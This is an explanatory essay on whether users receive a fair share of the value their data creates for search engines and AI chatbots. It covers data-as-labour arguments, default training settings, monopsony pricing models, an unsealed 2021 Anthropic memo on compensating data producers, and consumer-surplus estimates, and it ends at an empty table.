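# Do users get a fair share of the value their data creates for intelligent systems?

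## What users contribute to intelligent systems and what a fair share could mean

Search engines, recommender systems and AI chatbots depend partly on material that their users supply. Volunteers write encyclopedia articles, shoppers rate products, and people searching the web click one link and ignore another. Companies use the resulting records to improve these systems. User data is anything people produce by using or contributing to a digital service. Most of the people who supply it receive no money for it.

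The argument over whether users get too little in return for their data predates today's chatbots. In a 2018 article, Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Jaron Lanier, Glen Weyl and two co-authors asked whether we should treat data as labour. A year later, in *Measuring the Importance of User-Generated Content to Search Engines*, Vincent, Johnson and colleagues (2019) asked whether users give intelligent systems enough value to deserve more of the economic benefits. ChatGPT followed, trained on text from a very large number of people who had never heard of it. In *The Dimensions of Data Labor*, Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023) then offered a working definition of data labour: "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation". A person does data labour, in other words, when someone else can make money from the records the activity leaves, whether or not the person thinks of it as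 work. The data generator is the person whose writing, behaviour or feedback is recorded in the data.

### Content, behaviour and feedback

Content is what people make for others to see, such as a Wikipedia article, a photograph or a forum reply. The discussion site Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google for $60 million a year, according to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025). People who write such posts know they are publishing them, but they often have little idea who will use them later, or for what.

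Behavioural data is the trace people leave when they use a service. According to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, the company saves signed-in users' activity when the relevant setting is on, including their queries, the results they view, the ads they click, the places they look at in Maps and the articles they read in News. Google uses this history to run and personalise its services and to train generative AI models. People don't search in order to contribute to a model, but this kind of data is becoming more important. Min (2026), in *Is Google using your searches to train its AI?*, describes an industry that no longer relies only on text scraped from the web and increasingly mines everyday interactions.

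Feedback is a judgement on what a system has produced, such as a star rating, a thumbs-down, or a message telling a chatbot that it has the date wrong. Companies sometimes handle it under separate rules from other user data. For example, if a user turns off the search history setting, Google stops using their future activity to train generative AI, except for any feedback they send.

A user can contribute to an intelligent system in several ways during a single chat. They might paste in an essay they wrote, rephrase a request twice because the answers were poor, and point out which paragraph the chatbot misread.

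Developers, the companies that build intelligent systems from data and earn money from them, also pay for data labour. Scale AI pays crowd workers to label data, and Mercor connects AI laboratories with specialists who produce new material for hourly pay. Google sends some search histories to trained reviewers at outside firms, who decide whether an answer was low-quality, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one. A user who presses thumbs-down makes a rough version of the same judgement, without suggesting a better answer. In a closer comparison, Li and colleagues note that people label images for a fee on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and also label images when they complete reCAPTCHA, the test that websites use to tell human visitors from bots. Many people who complete reCAPTCHA do not know that anyone is keeping the labels.

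Paid annotators know the task and the rate before they start. They also follow the buyer's instructions and work on items the buyer chose, so their wages are a poor guide to what a user's occasional thumbs-down is worth.

Li and colleagues sorted data labour along six dimensions, several of which cut across the division into content, behaviour and feedback:

- legibility, or whether people know that someone is capturing their activity
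- end-use awareness, or whether they know how the record goes on to make money
- collaboration, or whether they produce the data together with others
- openness, or whether outsiders can take and use the result
- replaceability, or whether many other people could have supplied the same thing
- livelihood overlap, or whether the activity is also how they earn a living

A Wikipedia editor works with other editors, knows that the site keeps every edit, and can't stop a company from copying the article. A person using a search engine works alone and produces records that the company guards closely. Unlike either of them, an illustrator whose pictures end up in an image generator has an income at stake. In their 2023 scheme, Li and colleagues gave search logs as an example of labour that people do not know they perform, which is a little dated now that Google has a named switch for them.

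### Who has to object

The default setting for data sharing matters more than the option to change it. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reported in September 2026 that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that sharing is on by default for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, and off for business and education plans and for software developers who connect to OpenAI's models directly. The anoni.net community (2026), in *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats*, checked the help pages for Google's chatbot Gemini on 8 November and found that the "Keep Activity" setting is on by default for adults with personal accounts, with no distinction between free and paid plans.

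Anthropic has moved towards the same arrangement with its chatbot Claude. In August 2024 ABC News' *One Tech Tip* reported that Anthropic did not train on users' requests by default, though it took a thumbs up or down as permission to use that one response. A year later Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) opened chats on the Free, Pro and Max plans to training. Anthropic presents this as a choice, and its summary of the announcement says users opt in. Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* adds that the training option is already on when new users see it at sign-up. Both accounts can be true, but a user who clicks straight through ends up contributing their chats.

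Opting out of training late has limited effect. OpenAI applies an opt-out only to new conversations. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, a user's data stay in models the company has already trained and in training runs already under way.

Over the summer of 2026, Google began using histories from Search, Maps and several other services for training, and users who refused lost their history. Many people missed the email announcing the change, which did not mention AI in its subject line, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Google to stop blocking search history*. After a wave of criticism, Google said on 30 November that users would be able to keep their history and still refuse training. It had announced a similar change for Gemini chats two weeks earlier, according to McNeal (2026) in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*. Both changes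 are still rolling out.

These defaults complicate the familiar idea that people exchange their data for free services. ChatGPT Plus subscribers pay for the service, and OpenAI still trains its models on their conversations unless they opt out. It doesn't train on business customers' conversations unless they opt in. This doesn't prove that consumers could bargain for the same terms, because businesses also have trade secrets to protect and lawyers who read contracts.

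### From a forum post to a paying customer

Suppose someone writes a Reddit post explaining how to stop a particular dishwasher from leaking. The writer gets the use of the forum, answers to their own questions, and perhaps some thanks, but no money. In exchange, Reddit gets rights over the post through its terms of service.

Reddit is an aggregator, a company that collects many people's data and can use or license it. Advertisers pay Reddit to reach the readers attracted by posts like the dishwasher one. Google pays Reddit a lump sum to license the whole archive, so the post has no price of its own. Google, as the developer, can then train a model on the archive. An appliance-repair firm pays Google to use the model, and its staff ask about leaking dishwashers.

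Money has changed hands three times, and none of it has gone to the writer. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that this pattern is usual in large licensing deals. Developers also train on scraped collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as Li and colleagues describe in *A roadmap toward empowering the labor force behind AI* (2023). A developer who finds the post there pays neither the writer nor Reddit.

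### One contribution and all of them

The dishwasher post can take both routes because copying does not use it up. Reddit can license the same post to several developers and still show it to readers. Economists call such goods nonrival. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that data is nonrival only in principle, since datasets age and some uses make the data less valuable for others, as when a test's questions leak into training data and the test is no longer a reliable measure. They also stress that the value of data depends on what the buyer already holds. For example, a developer with a thousand dishwasher posts gains little from one more.

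That last point accounts for much of the confusion about what user data are worth. The marginal value of a contribution is what a system would lose if that one contribution went and all the others stayed. The total value of a kind of contribution is what the system would lose if all contributions of that kind went together. If V(S) stands for what the system earns with a set of data S, and N is all the data it has, then

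marginal value of contribution i = V(N) − V(N without i)

total value of a group G = V(N) − V(N without G)

Suppose ten people each post an explanation of how to fix the same leak, and a developer earns $1,000 a year from a system that learned the answer from those posts. Any one post is enough to teach the system, so the developer would lose nothing if one were removed. Each post therefore has a marginal value of zero, and the ten marginal values add up to zero, even though the developer would lose the whole $1,000 if all ten were removed. The developer could truthfully tell each writer that their post is worth nothing to it, although the ten writers together supply the $1,000.

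Marginal values can also add up to more than the total value. If the repair has two steps and only one person has described each, removing either description loses the full $1,000, so the two marginal values add up to $2,000. Paying everyone their marginal value would leave $1,000 unclaimed in the case of the ten writers and would require $1,000 more than is available in the case of the two. Other rules avoid this, such as the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

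These cases differ in replaceability, as Li and colleagues use the term. Far more people can fix a typo on Wikipedia than can write in a language missing from the training data. Li and colleagues expect such writers to have more power over developers, much as a translator of a rare language can ask for higher wages.

### Four standards of fairness

Users receive some value as consumer surplus rather than as payment. Consumer surplus is what a service is worth to its user minus what the user pays for it. A person who would pay up to $10 a month for a search engine and pays nothing has a surplus of $10 a month, and so does a subscriber who would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot and pays $20. The surplus does not depend on having contributed anything, so someone who has never posted anything can get as much from the dishwasher answer as the person who wrote it.

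Whether a surplus like this is a fair return depends on the standard of fairness, and people in this debate use at least four, often without saying which.

One standard of fairness is the price a competitive market would pay. If many developers had to bid against one another for a person's data, the price would tend towards the data's marginal value. On this view, unfairness comes from a lack of rival bidders, which economists call monopsony. Another standard divides the proceeds of the finished system in proportion to what each party contributed. It needs a rule for measuring contributions to a joint product, and different reasonable rules produce different shares.

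Another standard requires terms reached without domination, meaning that neither side can dictate terms that the other must take or leave. It concerns how the parties arrive at a price, and almost any price can satisfy it. Li and colleagues distinguish the power to withhold or delete one's own data from power over what a company does with everyone's data. A user setting grants at most the first kind of power. Under the least demanding standard, an exchange is fair if it leaves both sides better off than they would be without it.

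An invented example shows how much these can differ. A company runs a gardening forum with 1,000 active members and sells garden centres a plant-care assistant trained on the members' posts. After computing and other running costs, $100,000 a year remains to divide between the company and the gardeners. Without the posts, only $40,000 would remain, so the posts are worth $60,000 in total. Losing any one gardener's posts would cost the company $12.

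The gardeners receive no cash, but they can use the assistant for free, which is worth $5 a year to each of them. Each values the loss of privacy at $2. The company can change the terms at any time, and a gardener who refuses them loses their account and all their old posts.

A proportional share divides the money according to how much would be lost without each party's contribution. Of the $100,000, $60,000 would be lost without the gardeners' posts, and all of it would be lost without the company's own work. Dividing the money in the ratio 60 to 100 gives the gardeners $37,500, or $37.50 each.

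| Standard | What it requires for each gardener | Verdict on the present terms |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | $12 | Underpaid by $7 |
| Share proportional to contribution | $37.50 | Underpaid by $32.50 |
| Terms without domination | A real say in the terms, at whatever price | Unfair |
| Both sides better off | Anything above $2 | Fair, with the gardener $3 ahead |

Small differences in the facts change some verdicts but not others. If the gardeners mostly repeat one another, so that losing one costs the company $1 instead of $12, the free assistant is worth more than a competitive market would pay, but the proportional share is still $37.50. If the company starts paying each gardener $40 in cash and changes nothing else, it meets every standard except the one about domination. If the gardeners elect a council with the power to withdraw all the posts, and the council freely votes to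 let the company continue as before, the objection about domination no longer applies, even though the gardeners receive no more money.

Google's November change to search history resembles a weaker form of that last case. It pays users nothing, so it should not satisfy anyone who thinks they deserve a share of the proceeds. But users can now opt out of training without losing years of saved searches, though Google still sets the terms.

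## The view that users are underpaid workers

The idea that users are unpaid workers owes much to Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), Lanier criticised an online culture in which people neither pay for digital services nor receive money for what they contribute to them. He wanted people to earn money from their social media posts and other contributions.

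Lanier accepted that exchanging free data for free services is a form of barter, but he complained that people get the same services however much they contribute. Someone who writes a hundred careful repair guides gets the same free search engine as someone who never posts, so the guide writer has no financial reason to write another.

In 2018 Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, writing with Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and one other co-author, turned this complaint into an economic argument. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, they argued that companies treat user data as capital when they should treat it more like labour. Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner developed the same idea in chapter 5 of their book *Radical Markets*, published the same year. They compared data work with "women's work" and with African Americans' contributions to culture, which people once took for granted, to argue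 that valuable work can go unpaid because nobody classes it as work.

In an interview for Marketplace's *Should we be getting paid for providing data?*, Weyl also said that people fear losing their jobs to machine learning systems, yet those systems work only because of data that individuals supply.

### Data as capital and data as labour

A company that treats data as capital sees it as "natural exhaust" from consumption, there for the company to collect. If data is labour, it belongs to the people who produced it, and they should get most of the benefit. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues drew the contrast on five points:

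| Question | Data as capital | Data as labour |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the data? | Companies | Individuals |
| Whose effort should the money encourage? | Entrepreneurs' | Ordinary contributors' |
| What will people do if AI takes over their jobs? | Live on a universal basic income | Earn money from data work |
| Where will they find self-esteem? | Outside work | In the "digital dignity" of data work |
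| What is the bargain between users and companies? | Free services for free data | A labour market in which users have organised power |

They admit that the contrast is too stark. An intelligent system also needs computers, programmers and entrepreneurs, and user data exists only because a company tracks, records and organises what users do. They claim that users should get more than a negligible share.

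Proponents of this view also argue that paying for data would improve its quality. In *Should we treat data as labor?*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, Lanier and Weyl point out that workers respond to incentives by working harder and making better things. A company that pays nothing has to take whatever data people happen to leave behind. That data shows a lot about what they watch and buy, but much less about how a skilled person does a job, because skilled people expect a wage and their employers keep the records private. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues saw reCAPTCHA and the language-learning app Duolingo as ways for companies to avoid paying the people best able to supply good data.

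In 2018 they thought that free data might explain why AI had done so little for productivity. That argument looks weaker now, because developers have since built very capable systems largely from text they did not pay for. The narrower point about expertise has held up better, as the hourly pay of Mercor's specialists suggests.

Their evidence on who gets the money is also weaker than it looks. They note that Facebook, Google and Microsoft were worth about as much as Walmart or more, with between a tenth and a hundredth of its workforce. By their own "primitive" estimates, the share of these companies' output that went to wages was only a small fraction of the usual 60–70%. But a low wage share doesn't show that users earned the rest, which could equally be a return on software or the profit of a company with few competitors.

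### How "free" became the norm

Hardly any company pays users for their data, which is odd if paying would make everyone better off. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues attribute this partly to historical accident. Investors in the first internet boom funded growth in users and worried little about how a company would make money. The free software movement and Silicon Valley's counterculture, with its slogan "information wants to be free", taught people to expect online services at no charge. Google and then Facebook made money under those conditions by selling advertisements targeted with user data.

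Users got used to the exchange while the data was useful mainly for advertising. When it became valuable for training AI, the terms stayed the same. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues say few people knew the data had a productive use.

They also attribute it to the self-interest of the largest data collectors. Lanier calls these "siren servers", companies that grew enormous by profiting from a free environment. They get their data for little or nothing, and users who knew its value would probably ask for money. The whole economy might produce more if companies paid for data, but the siren servers would keep a smaller share of what it produced.

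Lanier and Weyl both worked at Microsoft, which has a stake in the paper's argument. The paper lists Microsoft among the companies that benefit from cheap data, but also suggests that Microsoft might gain if users came to see themselves as producers. Returning more of the gains to users could help companies that lag behind Facebook and Google in collecting data.

### How quickly the value of extra data falls

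A common reply is that one more person's data is worth almost nothing, which is true for simple problems. Suppose a company wants to know the average height of its customers. It learns a great deal from the first hundred measurements, but almost nothing from another hundred after the first million.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that more data lets a machine learning system take on new tasks as well as improve at old ones. A system with a little text might correct spelling, one with far more could translate, and answering a legal question might require more still. Many of the harder tasks cannot be attempted without plenty of examples. The value of extra data may therefore fall only gradually, or even rise if the harder tasks are worth much more than the easy ones.

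The dominance of a few large firms fits this view, as they point out, but it has other possible explanations. Social networks, for example, become more useful as more people join them, which would produce a few large firms even if extra data were worthless for training.

The speed of the decline matters because it sets how much a competitive market would pay. Suppose the value V of a system depends on the number of contributions n like this:

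V = k × n^a

Here k is a constant and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly value grows with the amount of data. One more contribution adds about a × V / n. If every contribution earns that amount, the n contributions together earn a × V. The exponent a is therefore the share of the system's value that a competitive market would pay for data.

If a is 0.5, doubling the data raises the system's value by 41%, and data generators should together receive half of that value. If a is 0.01, doubling the data raises the value by 0.7%, and they should receive 1%. In both cases each person's contribution may be worth a fraction of a cent, so we can't tell from the small value of a single contribution whether the combined payment should be large.

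The formula leaves out important complications, particularly that some people's data is far harder to replace than others'. But it shows what anyone making a claim about household income has to assume. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues wrote that data labour could become "a significant fraction of national income", citing a projection that AI might automate up to half of all jobs.

In an imaginary country that produces $200,000 a year per household, suppose intelligent systems account for 5% of that, or $10,000. If data generators received 65% of the $10,000, the traditional labour share in the whole economy, the average household would earn $6,500 a year, leaving only 35% for the programmers, the computers and the shareholders. The competitive payment per household is $1,000 if a is 0.1, and $100 if a is 0.01. Data could replace a salary only if intelligent systems made up a large part of the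 economy and data earned a large part of what they produce.

A more recent version of the argument values the work by its cost instead of its results. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training data from scratch. They argue that paying these people should be the largest expense in producing a model. Their estimate shows how much human effort the models depend on, but it is not a market price. A developer facing that bill would train on much less text, and most of the writers would have written anyway because they wanted to reach readers.

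### How a dominant buyer lowers the price

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that developers compete for data. Lanier and Weyl instead describe a monopsony, in which the siren servers are like the only large employer in a town.

Suppose each contribution is worth $10 to a company, which must offer everyone the same price. Users supply 100 contributions when the price is $1. They supply more when it rises, but not in proportion, so that the price has to quadruple to double the number of contributions. The company's profit then looks like this:

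| Price per contribution | Contributions | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 100 | $900 |
| $3.33 | 183 | $1,217 |
| $4.00 | 200 | $1,200 |
| $10.00 | 316 | $0 |

The company profits most when it pays $3.33 per contribution. Raising the price to $4 would bring in 17 more contributions, each worth $10, for a gain of $102. But the company would also have to pay an extra 67 cents for each of the 183 contributions it was already getting, which would cost about $123. If many companies were bidding for the same data, a rival could profitably outbid any price below $10, so the price would rise to $10.

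The general rule depends on the elasticity of supply, e, which is the percentage by which contributions increase when the price goes up by 1%. In the table e is 0.5. If v is what a contribution is worth to the company, w is the price and L is the number of contributions, then

profit = (v − w) × L

Raising the price by a dollar costs the company L, because it pays a dollar more for every contribution it already receives. It also brings in about e × L / w new contributions, each of which earns v − w. The best price is the one at which the cost and the gain are equal:

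L = (v − w) × e × L / w

which gives

w = v × e / (1 + e)

With v = $10, users get $6 when e is 1.5 and $3.33 when e is 0.5. When users can easily take their data elsewhere, e is very large and they get close to $10.

Users are underpaid here in the sense that they get less than the marginal value of their contributions. At $3.33, the company also gets 183 contributions instead of 316, although each of the other 133 would have been worth more to the company than it cost the user to provide.

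However, the formula never gives a price of zero, which is what most users receive in cash. A company would choose to pay nothing only if people supplied data without being paid. Suppose each contribution is worth $10 to the company, and users provide 300 for free by using a service, plus 20 more for each dollar of the price. If the company pays nothing, it makes $3,000. If it offers $1, it gets 320 contributions but makes only $2,880, and higher prices would reduce its profit further. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues think the siren servers also gain from keeping users unaware that their data has a value. Both calculations leave out the free service users get, which on a different view is their payment.

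### Evidence from Mechanical Turk and Bing

The key unknown in the formula is the elasticity of supply. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence about it, both from then-unpublished research, but give no exact figures for either.

On Mechanical Turk, Arindrajit Dube and three co-authors varied the pay for tasks at random and measured how much more work people did when the pay was higher. They found that this response, the elasticity of labour supply facing a single task-poster, was "well below unity". If task-posters set pay to maximise their profit, an elasticity of 1 would mean that workers get half of what their work is worth, and a lower elasticity means they get less.

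This result is striking because workers on the site can choose between many task-posters. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues reason that if even small task-posters have this much power over pay, a siren server should have far more. But the experiment measured how people who choose to do tasks for money on Mechanical Turk respond to a different wage, so it provides little evidence about people whose data is a by-product of looking something up.

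The other piece of evidence is closer to ordinary user data. Microsoft gives people loyalty points for searching on Bing, its search engine. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues used data from this programme to estimate how the number of searches by people already active in it changes with the reward. The elasticity was even smaller than on Mechanical Turk.

This could mean that Microsoft has great power over the price of searches, or that people have only so many things to look up. A person who needs a train time searches for it once, whether the reward is one point or five. Monopsony power depends on whether that person would switch to a search engine that paid better, and a study of active Bing users can't measure that. If people switched readily, competition could push the reward up to the full value of a search even if nobody searched more than before.

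Evidence that users barely respond to pay strengthens the case that companies can underpay them, but it weakens the case that paying them more would produce a great deal more data. If e were 0.1, a monopsonist would pay 91 cents for a contribution worth $10, and raising the price to $10 would bring in only 27% more contributions. If e were 0.5, the monopsonist would pay $3.33, and raising the price to $10 would bring in 73% more.

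Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues could answer that pay improves the quality of data even where it does little to increase the quantity. A reward might not make someone search more, but it might lead them to explain why a chatbot's answer was wrong. Neither experiment, as described, tested whether pay improves quality.

### Whether a search counts as work

Many people will find the idea of data labour strange. Julian Jonker, who teaches business ethics at the Wharton School, explains why with two cases. An investment analyst is playing the video game Call of Duty to relax when her spouse calls her to dinner. She says she is busy, and her spouse can fairly reply that she is only playing a game. If a professional player gave the same excuse while practising the same move, that reply would not work. His spouse could complain that he was working at dinner time, but not that he was doing nothing important.

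Jonker concludes that when we call something work, we give it priority over other activities and think the effort deserves pay and recognition. Most of the activity that produces user data fits neither part of this description well. When a professor uses a search engine while researching a paper, she is working for her university. Few people would say she is also working for the search company, even if the company learns something from her query.

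Jonker thinks this explains people's doubts about data labour without settling how the law should treat it. In his account, labour law exists largely because workers are usually in a weak bargaining position. Most people need a steady income and can get one only by selling their labour. An employer can generally manage without one worker more easily than that worker can manage without a wage. The employment contract also leaves many of the worker's duties unspecified, so the employer has wide discretion over what the worker must do.

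He finds a similar pattern online. Almost everyone who uses the internet hands over data to companies. A platform is barely affected when one person leaves, but that person may lose touch with friends or lose access to years of saved files. Since data can be useful in ways nobody expected when the company collected it, companies write terms that let them reuse it. Jonker's example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which data collected from Facebook for academic purposes was used to profile potential swing voters for Donald Trump's campaign.

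On this view, people who use a search engine need some of the protections of labour law because they have no say in the terms, even if searching is not hard work. Jonker adds that better information would not solve this, because a user who fully understands the terms can still only accept or refuse them.

Jonker reaches a similar conclusion to Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, but for a different reason, which affects what would help. They argue that a lack of competition keeps the price of data below its marginal value, so more competition should raise the price. Jonker argues that the marginal value of one person's data is close to zero, so even a platform with many rivals would have no reason to fear losing a single user. More bidders would not help any one of the ten people who explained how to fix the same dishwasher, but together they could withhold something valuable, which is why Jonker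 is interested in data unions.

His comparison has two problems. Users usually have less at stake than workers, since someone who gives up a search engine can still pay the rent. And many people who aren't workers also have a weak bargaining position. Bank customers and airline passengers can't negotiate their terms either, and the usual response is consumer protection law. The best reason to turn to labour law instead is that users supply data the product can't work without, which they could withhold as a group. That reason applies only to systems that depend on their users' data.

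### A memo inside Anthropic

Some people who build AI have reached a similar conclusion. A memo called "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers" circulated among Anthropic's leaders in the summer of 2021, a few months after the company was founded. It became public as an exhibit in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors over the company's use of their books. The fullest account of the memo is *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) by RadicalxChange, an advocacy group that Weyl founded. The group has campaigned for years for the kind of payment the memo describes.

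The memo argued that large, centralised companies were using "distributed human labor" to train AI models, and that they would concentrate the profits and, in the long run, make the labour obsolete. If nothing changed, it predicted, AI companies would go on taking the data while becoming more unpopular. Creators would get angry and try to restrict access to their work. Governments would eventually crack down, probably on AI in general rather than on this problem.

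The proposed remedy was a share of the profits. Each trained model would become something like a separate company, and the people whose data went into it would hold equity in proportion to their contribution. The author called this "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age." Companies would grant the equity voluntarily at first, then it would become a norm, and later a legal right.

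For example, suppose a model made a profit of $1 billion a year and its contributors together held a fifth of the equity. If 100 million people had contributed equally, each would receive $2 a year. A writer who had contributed ten thousand times as much as the average person would receive about $20,000. The scheme would matter most to people who had supplied a lot of valuable data, and it would need a way to identify them.

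The memo's author described the contribution as labour but proposed to reward it as capital, an odd mixture by the standards of the 2018 paper. RadicalxChange sees an advantage in equity because part-owners are harder to cut off than people who receive a transfer that politicians can end. Equity also pays in proportion to the model's success, which nobody knows when the data is contributed. But shares do not by themselves give their holders any bargaining power. Jonker makes this point about individual ownership of data, and expects that many people would sell or give away their rights if they could.

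Accounts conflict over who wrote the memo. RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity*, a March 2026 newsletter, credits Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In its later essay, the group says that the author is unknown and that margin notes show that Amodei, the co-founder Chris Olah and the researcher Andy Jones all took the proposal seriously. Weyl and Castro Fernandez, in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, refer to documents from Olah and Amodei. The later essay is safer to rely on because it separates the memo from the comments on it. All three accounts come from Weyl or the group he founded.

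The uncertainty matters when asking why Anthropic did not go ahead. According to the newsletter, Amodei wrote that the arrangement "might not work itself out due to collective action problems or blunt government action." RadicalxChange attributes the collective action problem to competition, since no company can afford to pay for data while its rivals train on the same material for free. This explanation is plausible, but it is RadicalxChange's and not a quotation from Amodei. In a margin note quoted in the later essay, Amodei wrote that things might eventually settle into this arrangement, "but not without a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony". He hoped to avoid that by proposing the solution at the start.

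Competition discourages a developer from paying users for their data when its rivals don't. Suppose two developers each earn $100 million a year from similar models, and each would owe $20 million to the people who generate its data. If only one pays, the other has $20 million more to spend on computers and researchers. Both might prefer a rule that made them both pay over the risk of a public backlash, but neither gains by paying first.

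RadicalxChange's newsletter says that Amodei arrived "independently" at RadicalxChange's thesis, but that's hard to establish, since Lanier's book had been out for eight years by the time of the memo and *Radical Markets* for three. The memo shows that people at the top of an AI company thought seriously about owing money to the people behind its data, but not how much they owed. Anthropic had tried to value data for its own purposes. The exhibits listed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026) include a financial model for valuing tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes, from different sources. The court let the company keep the financial model's figures secret because they would reveal which sources contributed most to performance.

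In its fair-use ruling in the same case, the court took a very different view of training. According to the US Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, it compared training to an aspiring writer reading and memorising many books for inspiration. Such a reader pays for the books but owes their authors no share of later earnings. The court did object to Anthropic's library of pirated copies. The company later settled the authors' piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a judge has given the deal final approval.

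Authors have won money over how Anthropic obtained their books, but not a continuing share in what it built from them. According to RadicalxChange, no AI company has created or publicly proposed the equity scheme in the memo. Even if one created it, contributors would depend on the company's goodwill until the law gave them a right to their shares.

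## The view that free services already pay users

One view is that users have already been compensated for their data with free search results, maps and chatbot answers. A barter can be fair without cash, and this one may even favour users. The equity scheme in Anthropic's memo makes sense only if the people who supplied the data have not yet been compensated.

One argument for this view is that companies can compete for users by improving their services instead of offering cash. Suppose a search engine earns $70 a year from each user and spends $30 on running the service. A rival could spend $50 on a better service, win those users and still keep $20. If enough companies do this, most of the $70 reaches users as better search results, even though the price stays at zero. A company with monopsony power can keep more of the money because it faces less competition for users.

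Free services also treat people more equally than payments might. Advertisers pay more to reach people with more to spend, yet a student in Lagos gets the same Instagram as a banker in Zurich. If Instagram's owner, Meta, paid them according to what their data earned, the banker would get most of the money. Meta would also have to send billions of small payments, some worth less than they cost to send.

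### The price of giving up a service

Whether free services are a fair exchange for users' data depends on what the services are worth to users, which is hard to tell when nobody pays for them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, tried to measure this by asking people how much money they would accept to give up the services.

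In their main experiment, American Facebook users each made one choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a sum of money, which varied between participants from $1 to $1,000. The median valuation is the sum at which half of users would take the money. To encourage honest answers, the researchers carried out the choice of one participant in every 200. If that person had chosen the money, they received it once the researchers had checked that they had stayed off Facebook for the month. Someone who was willing to leave for $50 but refused the offer to make a point therefore risked missing out on the money.

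The researchers also ran a laboratory study in which European students made choices with real money at stake. For whole categories of service, such as all search engines, they used a cheaper online survey in which Americans made hypothetical choices.

| Service given up | Median valuation | Real money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, US users, 2016 | $48.49 a month | Yes |
| Facebook, US users, 2017 | $37.76 a month | Yes |
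| WhatsApp, European students | €536 a month | Yes |
| Digital maps, European students | €59 a month | Yes |
| Instagram, European students | €6.79 a month | Yes |
| All search engines, US, 2017 | $17,530 a year | No |
| All email, US, 2017 | $8,414 a year | No |
| All social media, US, 2017 | $322 a year | No |

In *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution about an earlier version of the research, an economist found the enormous figure for search hard to believe. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that it is so high because many people need a search engine for their jobs and the question covered the loss of every search engine at once.

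Another part of the same paper gives more reason for doubt. Participants repeatedly picked the best and worst options from lists that mixed losing a service with losing part of a year's pay. In the resulting ranking, a year without search engines was worse than earning $500 less but better than earning $1,000 less. That puts the value of a year of search below $1,000, which is less than a seventeenth of $17,530.

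The researchers explain that the ranking is closer to what people would pay for a service, which is usually less than what they would demand to give it up. The two methods put the services in a very similar order, so the results are better evidence that people value search more than streamed music than of either's dollar value. The Facebook figures are more reliable, but they don't fit well with the rest. At $37.76 a month, Facebook alone comes to $453 a year, more than the $322 for all social media, although the samples were different.

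### What chatbots are worth to their users

The same three researchers and two others have since made a similar estimate for AI in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026). In March 2026 they surveyed 1,908 American users, asking each whether they would give up all tools like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for a month in return for one of seven sums between $1 and $500. The choices were hypothetical.

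The average valuation was $124.50 a month. Across 115 million American users, that comes to a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. The researchers compare this with the roughly $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft for such tools in 2025, and conclude that consumers get most of the benefit. This fits an older estimate they cite from the economist William Nordhaus, that innovators kept only about 3% of the gains from major technological advances in the late twentieth century.

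*What is generative AI worth?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page that tracks the estimate, put the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, and the average valuation had fallen slightly.

However, the median valuation in March was only about $11.50 a month, which means half of users would have gone a month without any chatbot for less than $12. The average is more than ten times higher because some people value the tools very highly, and 12% of respondents refused even $500. The researchers capped valuations at $500, so the true average could be higher still.

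Earlier figures also show that the total surplus can be very large while the typical user would barely miss the service. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated a surplus of $97 billion for 2024, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). In a small survey that December, the median user wanted 52 cents to give up the tools for a month.

### What companies could pay out

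If Meta had divided all its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 among its daily users in cash, each would have received about $17.75, or $71 a year at the same rate. Meta (2026), which makes most of its money from advertising, reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the quarter. About 3.64 billion people used at least one of its apps each day, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

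Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or $68 billion a year at that rate. The annual figure will date quickly, because revenue grew by 47% in that quarter alone. In the March survey, 18.7% of American AI users said they used Claude, which would be about 22 million people, so 100 million worldwide is a reasonable guess. Claude also learned from people who have never used it, so the last row of the table divides the revenue among 5 billion people, a rough guess at how many have written something online.

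| Company | Who shares the money | Each person's share of a tenth of revenue, per year | Each person's share of all revenue, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
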